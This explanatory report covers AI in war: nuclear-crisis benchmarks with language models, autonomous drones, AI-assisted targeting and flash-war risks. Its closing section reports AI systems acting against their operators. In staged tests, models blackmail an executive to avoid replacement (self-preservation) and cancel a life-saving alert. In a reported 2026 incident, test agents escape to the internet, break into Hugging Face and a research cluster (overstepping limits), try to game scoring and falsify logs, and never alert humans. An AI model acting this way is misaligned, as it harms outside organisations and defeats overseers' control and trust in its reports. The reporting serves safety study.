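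The answers were also unstable. They matched across all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and not in others, though only the order of the options had changed. A model's record on escalation also did not predict its other answers. Gemini chose restraint in crises more often than any other model, but it advised against cooperating in 69% of its answers on arms control.

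Models threaten nuclear force quite readily in both the benchmark and Payne's games, but nuclear strikes are rare in the benchmark and occur in nearly all of his games. Part of this gap arises because the benchmark result counts individual choices, while Payne's counts whole games. His games averaged about 31 choices across both players. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of all games would contain at least one.

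Differences between the models don't fully explain the large gap that remains, because GPT-5.2, the only model that took both tests, behaved very differently in each. It chose nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its benchmark answers but reached that level in every game with a deadline.

### What the designs can show

The rules of Payne's game reward brinkmanship. Territory moves toward the side that takes the more extreme action, so a model that made concessions would usually lose some. A model could even win by attacking its enemy's cities, because mutual destruction occurs only if both sides choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. A real country attacked this way would probably fire back. The lack of concessions, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", is not very puzzling under these rules.

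The scenarios also encourage escalation. In one, backing down will make allies defect. Another includes the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that attacks is arguably following instructions. Still, the design doesn't make escalation inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, neither side went beyond nuclear signals in 40 turns.

The effect of deadlines is uncertain for a related reason. Most of the scenarios with deadlines also carried a greater threat of destruction, which might explain the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour. Payne says he can't fully separate the two effects. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a deadline game about mining rights, where nobody threatened its survival, and the benchmark's sentences about survival changed its behaviour only modestly. The deadline therefore probably mattered, though eight games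 are too few to show how much.

The benchmark has nearly the opposite weaknesses. A model gets no reward for winning, faces no enemy that responds, and makes choices that have no later consequences. It also can't negotiate, consult an ally or ask for more information. When a small rerun added "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Across all four topics, models that chose it mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

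Wording affects the results of both designs. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording a military crisis, or just asking again, changed the models' decisions. They also report Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. One set of English prompts is therefore not enough to conclude that a model is warlike or peaceful.

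Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people answer the same questions as the models. Payne contrasts his models with the real leaders who have avoided nuclear war since 1945, but those leaders faced real deaths and weren't playing for points. A fair comparison would have officers or diplomats play his game under the same rules. They might also use nuclear weapons often, which would suggest that the game explains the result more than AI does.

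The models' training text also includes a great deal about this subject. Some of the Cold War writing on strategy treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and Payne remarks that some of Gemini's statements could have come from a classic book on nuclear bargaining. His fictional leaders closely resemble John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev. Payne argues that the history can't have dictated the models' choices, because the three models behaved very differently with the same profiles. This is a fair point, but all three could still have learned from the same books that a leader must never look weak.

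A model may also recognise that it is playing a game. Territory scores, numbered turns and a fixed deadline are strong hints, and GPT-5.2 wrote that "endgame logic dominates" when explaining its final strike. A model's choices in a game may not show what it would advise in a real crisis, just as people's moves in a board game don't show how they would command an army. However, a model that can't tell a real crisis from a game might give the same advice in both.

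For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed AI players with a border dispute. They concluded that nobody knows whether the escalation comes from the rules, the scenario, the training text or something else about the models. Researchers could start to separate these possible causes by rerunning Payne's tournament with rules that punish escalation. If the models still used nuclear weapons in most games, that would be much more worrying.

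### Launch authority and bad advice

No model in these studies controlled a weapon, and there is little sign that one soon will. According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states but Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne and Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at Princeton University, told reporters that no country is likely to give AI control of its arsenal soon. Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep that control, since a machine that could launch missiles without them could start a war they don't want.

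The more likely danger is that a leader makes the decision but relies on a machine's advice, and has so little time that approval becomes a formality, as can happen in targeting. A president with ten minutes to respond to an apparent missile attack would keep control, as promised, but have no time to check the software's reasoning.

Zhao, quoted by Jacobs, says that extremely short timelines may give military planners "stronger incentives to rely on AI". Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could contribute to a nuclear war by reinforcing leaders' blind spots, overloading them with information and speeding up escalation.

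Payne's results show how people might come to trust an AI adviser too much. His models usually predicted their opponents fairly well, but they made some of their worst mistakes just before a deadline. In one game, Claude was far ahead on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign that its resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. People who trust an adviser because it is usually right may not discover this weakness until they most need good advice.

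A model could also calm a leader down. "No escalation" was the most common answer in the benchmark, so a president inclined to strike might well get more cautious advice from a model than from his generals. But he would probably ask only once, and on about a quarter of the escalation prompts, asking again could have changed whether the answer included a nuclear recommendation.

These studies show what models recommend, not whether leaders would follow the advice. None of them put a person in charge and gave that person a model's advice, which would test the danger most directly. According to Zhao, major powers already use AI in war games, but it is unclear how far they use it to support actual military decisions. Armies already use software to suggest targets in real wars, so commanders don't reject a machine's advice on principle.

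The seven states' commitments cover the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the briefing that precedes it, so they don't address this danger. Governments could extend them by requiring staff to ask a model every question several times, in different words, and to tell the leader when the answers conflict. That would expose the kind of instability that Jensen and colleagues found, if the crisis left enough time.

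## The battlefield record

In real wars, software already finds targets, ranks them and steers weapons into them. It is harder to tell whether software has also chosen whom to kill, because most of the evidence comes from a warring side or from the weapons' makers.

### Libya in 2020

In 2021 a UN Panel of Experts published a 548-page report on the civil war in Libya. Based on one paragraph, news outlets announced that autonomous weapons might have hunted people for the first time. Rešlová reprints the paragraph in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In March 2020, UN-backed government forces attacked troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. The panel wrote that remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives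 onto its target. According to the panel, its programming let it attack without a data link to its operator.

None of this establishes that a drone killed anyone autonomously. The word "or" means that piloted drones could have done all the hunting. A drone that can attack without a data link may still have one, and the panel doesn't say whether the operators were using theirs. It also doesn't attribute any death to a Kargu-2. The sentence that mentions "significant casualties" seems to be about the anti-aircraft systems that the drones were defeating, though The Verge, in an article also reprinted by Rešlová, took the casualties to be Haftar's soldiers.

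Two experts who spoke to The Verge read the paragraph differently. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the attackers used drones with machine learning to find their targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London said the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had. The government's forces also used howitzers and long-range missiles in the fighting, so it is hard to tell which weapons caused which casualties. Better evidence may never turn up, because a Kargu-2 looks the same to a witness whether a person or its own software is steering it.

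The case still matters because the Kargu-2 is, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, an anti-personnel weapon. Software that looks for people in a camera picture could mistake a child for a soldier. Israel's Harpy, a much older autonomous weapon, can't make that mistake. It circles for up to nine hours and dives onto any air-defence radar it detects, and civilians don't carry such radars.

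### Ukraine's drones

Most AI-guided drones in Ukraine use the AI only in the last seconds of an attack. A pilot normally steers by the drone's video feed, but the enemy can jam the connection. The usual remedy is to let the pilot mark a target, which software then tracks on camera and steers toward even if the connection fails. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* describes a Ukrainian drone that hit a Russian tank this way in November 2025, and a guidance package that takes over for the final 500 metres. The Bumblebee, made by a venture backed by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, can also hit its target after losing contact with its pilot, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*. None of these systems is an autonomous weapon as long as a person chooses the target.

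Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about what would clearly be a fully autonomous attack, carried out as a test two years earlier. The magazine reported his account in June 2026, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) repeats its headline. He said ten quadcopters flew toward the front line near Bakhmut to attack whatever they found, with no video and no connection to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, in a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware. Piloted drones went to look afterwards, and the team concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

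If he is right, this is the clearest known case of software selecting and killing a person. But the account depends on a man who makes such drones and, according to Small Wars Journal, wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Nobody watched the attacks as they happened, and many other things near a front line could have killed the soldiers. McAuliffe also doubts that pre-programmed drones selected their own targets.

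There is more physical evidence from Zaporizhzhia, where a small Russian drone killed three civilians beside a petrol station on 6 July 2026. Kramer's New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), gives the conclusions of Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators. Russian operators sent the drone to that particular station, but its software was supposed to find the exact target there, probably propane tanks. The drones had no antennas. Their Nvidia minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each, contained pictures of the terrain for navigation and code that showed which objects the drones had been trained to attack. Investigators could read this data because it was unencrypted. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone was one of about six flying together, none of them transmitting radio signals.

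Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains that a missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone can also follow a programmed route without one. The code is much better evidence, but only the Ukrainian side has described it. The reporters saw two other drones, which had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were its own. The reporters did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) said the attack would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians. Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reported her saying in an earlier interview that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield.

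Even if the Ukrainian findings are right, it is debatable how autonomous the attack was. Headlines called it fully autonomous, while McAuliffe calls it partially autonomous. A person chose the petrol station and software was to choose the tank, so the answer depends on whether the station or the tank counts as the target. The software's choice also doesn't seem to have caused the deaths. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching its target. A piloted drone could have crashed too, and people made the decision to send explosives to a petrol station in a city.

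Other cases suggest this was not a one-off. Russia has used a drone called the V2U since early 2025, and Ukrainian analysts found that versions from late that year had no communications hardware. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says Ukraine has tested drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza reports no known deaths from those tests. But the two armies have used millions of drones. Reliable numbers don't exist, but McAuliffe thinks only a small percentage have used AI to recognise targets, navigate or guide themselves. The share that choose their own targets must be smaller still.

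### Israel's target lists in Gaza

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza. One tracked mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. The Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender rates people by their suspected links to Palestinian armed groups. "Where's Daddy?" is supposed to tell the army when a suspect has arrived at a particular place, so that it can attack him there. These tools are examples of AI-assisted targeting because they recommend or locate targets but don't fire weapons.

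The most serious allegations come from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for the magazine +972. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. The officers knew it was right only about 90% of the time. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man, and called the human role a "rubber stamp", according to Longreads (2024). An intelligence source told Middle East Eye that having a person review every target was "not feasible at all", as The Conversation reports.

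The military rejects this description. In a statement quoted by Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of confirmed fighters whom soldiers could attack. The military says analysts must examine each target independently and an officer must approve any recommendation. It told the Washington Post, in a report carried by NZ Herald, that the tools had if anything "minimised collateral damage" and made targeting more accurate.

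These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. An army can require an independent check and still have officers who skip it under pressure. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence institute, finds stronger evidence of speed than of accuracy. It also acknowledges that nobody can fully check the claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders.

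Human decisions also contributed to civilian deaths. +972 described a permissive policy on casualties, and a critic quoted by NZ Herald said the army appeared to accept more civilian deaths per attack than before. Software that produces more targets lets an army apply such a policy more often, so the two together can cause many more deaths than either would alone.

### American targeting in Iran

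The United States used AI-assisted targeting on a much larger scale in 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the software, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Computer vision draws a box around a possible target. A user can select it, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Maven also used Anthropic's Claude to answer questions and look for patterns, despite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

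American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled down.

It is less clear how much of this was due to AI. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If American forces managed about half as much in 2003 without Maven, the software can't have multiplied their total striking power by ten. It may have multiplied each analyst's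 output by that much. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the work of a 2003 targeting team of more than 2,000.

The White House said every target was military. The New York Times and other outlets reported destroyed civilian facilities, and critics blamed overreliance on AI. Neither claim is easy to check. A strike on the wrong building can result from an outdated map, a bad decision by an officer or a software error, and the public can't tell which without the military's records. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how well Maven had performed.

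### How approval becomes a formality

At 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve 180 targets in an hour. If one in ten is wrong, as the sources said of Lavender, 18 of those approvals would be mistakes. An officer who checked only that the target was a man would catch any woman the software had marked by accident, but would miss every man wrongly marked as a fighter. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 would be on the list by mistake.

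More time would help only if the officer could use it to learn something new. An officer who sees only the score and the data behind it will tend to repeat the software's mistakes, however long they look. Finding out that a suspect has passed his phone to a cousin might take a call to an informant or a day of surveillance. Automation bias also grows when the software is usually right, since an officer who has seen nine correct recommendations has less reason to check the tenth.

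Large numbers of targets don't prove that nobody checked them, because many people can review targets at the same time. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which sounds close to the pace described in Gaza, but if 20 reviewers were always on duty and divided the targets equally, each would have nearly half an hour per target. Planners could also have chosen bases and command posts long before the war.

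No review times are public for Iran. RTÉ reports that Admiral Cooper said people would always make the final decisions and that AI could cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds. Officers may have had more time to think if those seconds were spent collecting data, but they had almost none if the seconds included the decision itself. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* cites experts who see human oversight shrinking to a rubber stamp. The worry is reasonable, but for Iran it is so far an inference from the pace, whereas for Gaza it comes from people who say they did the approving.

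### When Patriots shot down their own side

Nominal human control was already a problem in 2003, when the weapons involved had nothing like today's AI. During the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, another Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16. The following week, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18, which SpaceNews lists among the fatal accidents. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, 18% of Patriot engagements in that war were against friendly aircraft, a figure that two out of 11 engagements would give.

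One cause was that real enemies were so rare. In the first 30 days the batteries might have faced nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to Brookings, which cites the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee. Suppose a system recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in a thousand for one. If all those flights came within its range, an operator who trusted it completely would fire on friendly aircraft 41 times and respond to nine real attacks.

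Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army laboratory who knew the Patriot well, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Brookings thinks automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the Tornado shootdown, though other safeguards could have prevented it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had less chance of identifying the aircraft correctly.

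The Patriots fired on their own side because their rules failed in circumstances their designers had not handled well and because people relied on them too much, not because the systems had any hostile aim. Misidentification persists despite better technology. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after taking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine, and both airmen ejected safely. That case doesn't show that automation caused the mistake.

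The Patriot record also shows why armies keep using automation. The Defense Science Board called the Patriot's defence against missiles in Iraq a "substantial success". An incoming missile leaves so little time that a crew checking everything by hand might be killed before it finished.

### The military case for autonomy

Jamming is the best-documented reason to give weapons more autonomy. A drone that can finish its mission without a radio link can keep going when the enemy cuts the signal. Drone pilots have also become prime targets in Ukraine, so a drone that needs no pilot nearby can save lives on its own side. Both armies pay for the technology and keep using it under fire, so the evidence for these advantages doesn't depend on manufacturers' promises.

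Autonomy over longer distances is less proven. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could develop an error on the way and endanger civilians or its own side. He expects drones to need operators for years.

Speed is a clear advantage in missile defence, and exercises with Maven show that it can save a great deal of labour. But hitting more targets doesn't necessarily win a war sooner, because the targets have to matter to the enemy, and an army that can find a thousand a day may start to include less important ones. Nobody has published evidence from Iran or Gaza that would separate the military effect of faster targeting from the effect of the amount of bombing.

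Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than people. In a 2013 report that Rešlová reprints, Christof Heyns, then a UN human rights expert, set out the argument that soldiers are not always a high standard, so an autonomous weapon could be an improvement without being perfect. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software that would stop a robot from making an unlawful attack. Heyns wrote that armies might even be obliged to use autonomous weapons if the weapons obeyed the law better than soldiers did. Kramer reports a newer version of the argument, from some experts who want future weapons to carry AI because an ordinary shell can't detect what it is about to hit.

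The argument that more accurate AI weapons could spare civilians is a serious one, since a shell that could turn away from a school bus would be better than one that could not. But its supporters need to show that armies use the accuracy this way, and there is little evidence that they do. Israel says it has reduced collateral damage but has not released data that would let others test the claim. Russia seems to have used its new drones to aim at petrol pumps. No army has published a fair test, which would compare civilian deaths in similar attacks with and without AI.

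### Could machines start a "flash war"?

If speed wins battles, each side has a reason to remove people from its systems, because they are usually the slowest part. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), has warned that this could lead to a "flash war", in which opposing systems escalate before anyone can intervene.

Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with autonomous boats. One boat turns suddenly, and the other side's software classifies the turn as an attack and jams the first boat's radar. The first boat is programmed to treat jamming as the start of an attack, so it fires. Boats on both sides then join in. Within a minute, the officers on shore have to report a battle to their governments, even though every boat followed its instructions and neither government wanted to fight.

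The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as trading programs reacted to the market and to each other. Regulators now use circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too fast. Scharre argues in CNAS (2018) that battlefields have nothing similar. Nobody has the authority to stop both armies, as an exchange can stop all its traders. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that, for the same reason, a person in the decision loop may only delay the escalation. An officer who pauses his own boats leaves them exposed if the enemy's boats keep firing.

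Several parts of this argument have precedents. Trading programs have triggered each other's trades, automated weapons have fired at the wrong aircraft because of a false alarm, and AI models playing leaders in simulated nuclear crises have mistaken accidents for deliberate attacks. But no known war has started or spread because two opposing autonomous systems reacted to each other. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, acknowledges the lack of historical data on how such weapons affect crises, but argues that predictions are still justified because defence planners have always had to make them.

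The comparison with markets is also limited by the speed of weapons. A share price can change in a thousandth of a second, but a drone needs minutes to reach its target and an army needs days to move, no matter how fast the software is. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyberattacks, jamming and short-range fights, where decisions take up most of the time. Long-range missile attacks usually come with some warning, and a government that has ten minutes to reply gains little by replying in one second.

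Even if a fight began in seconds, people would still have to turn it into a war by sending reinforcements or bombing cities. They might do so if they believed the enemy had attacked on purpose. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado caused no conflict because Britain and the United States were allies and could work out what had happened. The same mistake between rivals in a crisis could be much more dangerous.

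Autonomous weapons could also lead to war gradually. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the attacker's casualties, which makes attacking less politically damaging. Governments might then start more small conflicts, some of which could grow. This could happen if politicians simply find it easier to risk drones than soldiers, even without split-second escalation or superintelligence. It is still a prediction, and the war in Ukraine shows that an army can use huge numbers of drones and still suffer heavy losses.

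### Fact, trend and conjecture

AI has already partly taken over the work that leads up to an attack. The United States and Israel use software to find and propose targets in large numbers, and drones in Ukraine finish attacks after losing contact with their pilots. Automated defences have also killed people on their own side. There is strong evidence that weapons in Ukraine have begun to select their own targets, but weaker evidence that this has killed anyone. The Bakhmut account depends on one witness with a stake in the claim, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia crashed before it reached the target it was looking for.

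The trend is toward less supervision. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the Red Cross said that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain objects, for short periods, under close supervision and in areas without civilians. A drone that hunts for propane tanks in a city with no radio link still attacks an object, but it fails most of the other conditions. The hardware is cheap, and McAuliffe considers a battlefield with thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible within a few years. Kokhanovskyy is building a 64-drone battery that will intercept targets and need people only at the last step. Ukraine's rules and the technical limits described by UNN could slow this trend, but an army that is losing its pilots to enemy fire has strong reasons to change its rules.

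A flash war and an army in which AI decides whom to fight and why both remain conjecture, although some ingredients of a flash war exist. In each of these wars, people chose the enemy, sent the weapons and decided how many civilian deaths to accept. No weapon in these cases defied its operators to pursue an aim of its own.

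## AI systems acting against their operators: tests and incidents

AI agents have gone against their operators' instructions many times, though none of them controlled a weapon. Some did so in tests where researchers invented the company, the people and the danger, while others broke into the computers of real organisations.

### A fictional company and a trapped executive

The best-known staged test is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to replace the model that afternoon with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

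In a harsher scenario, the fictional executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. An automatic alert would bring rescuers. The model could cancel the alert, but its instructions allowed this only in cases such as false alarms. More than half of the models cancelled it, which would have killed a real person in the executive's position.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints some of Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic found that models from every major developer in its study did something harmful at least some of the time, but in 2025 it knew of no such case in real use.

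The researchers called the server room scenario extremely contrived. The blackmail scenario was artificial too. Its emails put the affair and the replacement side by side, so a model could hardly miss the connection. The set-up also left the model few harmless ways to keep its goal, whereas an employee in real trouble could talk to a colleague, hire a lawyer or look for another job. The rates therefore show that models will blackmail someone when researchers leave them few other options, but not how often a model would do it in an ordinary office.

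Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it wrote that the situation was a test. Tests may therefore make models look safer than they are. But researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and the model may have been more likely to call the situation real in runs where it was already heading toward blackmail.

Anthropic has reported that its models, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), no longer blackmail anyone in this test. Training may have removed the tendency, or the models may have become better at recognizing a well-known test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the same autumn, often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. The absence of blackmail is encouraging,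 but it is weak evidence about other kinds of misconduct.

### The comparison with talking apes

Some of the sharpest criticism of such studies comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models itself. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and had no strong theory. They recommend that research on scheming avoid the same mistakes.

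The most famous of those apes was Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who seemed to make sentences in sign language. His trainer later studied the recordings and concluded that Nim had mostly been copying the people around him. A leading prompt could have a similar effect on a model. If the emails mention an affair, a threat and a deadline, a model trained on many stories may continue this one in the obvious way.

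The charge of relying on anecdotes doesn't fit the Anthropic study very well, because it reported rates over many runs and compared different versions of the scenario. The charge of attributing human traits to models fits better, because the study compares the models to disloyal employees and attributes the harm to "deliberate strategic reasoning", which a transcript can't establish. The study also has no theory to predict how a model would behave outside the fictional company.

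Anthropic's researchers defended the approach in the study, saying they were stress-testing the models to find dangerous behaviour before it caused real harm. Car makers similarly test cars in crashes that few drivers will ever have. This is a good reason to run the tests, but it doesn't justify using the rates to predict everyday behaviour, and it doesn't answer the objection to describing the models in human terms.

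Tests not designed to provoke misconduct are better evidence on that point. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* that the UK institute found agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, about 8%.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The largest known case also began with a test. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had left several safeguards off to see the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, had no part in running the test.

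OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for each other on an internal system and some of them reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed part of this late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity disabled the internal system. OpenAI rebuilt the system, incidentally erasing the notes, and restarted its tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board by the next day.

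On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the other agents. The next day agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. In its technical report, OpenAI says they did this on 41 production servers. The agents also obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of data, and copied four private code repositories.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the case with another research group, Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

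Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring and had locked the agents out by 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reports that the company found no tampering with its public models and data. At that point the company was still checking whether customers' data was affected, and it had reported the attack to the police without knowing who the attacker was. AI safeguards hindered the company more than they hindered the attackers. It first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked this, so it used an open model on its own computers instead.

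After OpenAI restarted its tests, its monitoring raised no new alarm about the agents until 19 July. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. The company discovered its role in the attack almost by accident. According to the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials its agents had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

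### What the agents were after

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to cheat. It explained that they had guessed its platform might hold the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

METR found a slightly different motive. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any of the tasks, but they had read a public description of the test and expected a second check on how they had got the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers and received full marks without the attack.

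METR's evidence came largely from the agents' chains of thought, the notes a model writes while working on a task. Words such as "wanted" are shorthand for what these notes contain. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scoring system, 89 showed interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents. METR classed the main motive as understanding the scoring for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

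Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had not trained its agents well enough to stop and report that a task was broken.

The agents' cooperation is harder to explain by cheating alone. They divided up the work, appointed coordinators and made rules for pausing or vetoing risky steps. Some ruined their own chances on a task to gather information for the rest, and one wrote that it "should obey collective". OpenAI had trained some agents to work together on shared tasks, and it thinks the habit spread to situations where it had not allowed cooperation. But the agents also got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and acted on false theories.

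Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but usually went ahead anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. In the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR had, no agent tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it.

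At least a fifth of the agents also showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed small test falsifications. In the cases METR saw, the agents meant to fool the automatic scorer, not a person. But some agents labelled harmful material as routine tests when they sent it to Hugging Face, which could have fooled anyone who read the label.

The investigation had serious limits. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions, but OpenAI set the period to be examined and could remove confidential material, though METR reports that nothing important was removed without disclosure. The investigators spent six days on site and could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, although about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on that model. METR noticed no lies in the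 model's analysis but couldn't rule them out, and found that it tended to describe the agents' behavior charitably. The findings on motives depend on this analysis, unlike the figures for servers and stolen files.

### Breaches by other companies' models

According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by late September that its models might have bypassed their security, disrupted their services or otherwise affected their websites. Some of its agents had used public wiki pages as message boards, and someone then had to clean up the pages.

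Anthropic, Meta and Google have also acknowledged breaches, which all three traced to tests wrongly connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, the Anadolu Agency reported. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes how one of these models spread harmful software to outsiders. In October, India's cybersecurity agency announced that several AI developers had reported similar cases in the country. An official named OpenAI and Anthropic in The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*.

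| Date | System | Harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed July 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | Malicious software ran on 15 real systems, and the agent used exposed credentials to enter a security firm's systems | SC Media |
| Confirmed August 2026 | A Meta model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | Unspecified changes to another company's internal systems | Tom's Guide |
| Acknowledged by October 2026 | A Google model | Unauthorised access to real computer systems | Tom's Guide |
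| Announced 15 October 2026 | Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an official | Access to Indian organisations' business records, including personal data | The Indian Express |

Claude Mythos 5 is much newer than Claude Haiku 4.5, so Anthropic's success against blackmail did not stop its later models from getting into other people's computers.

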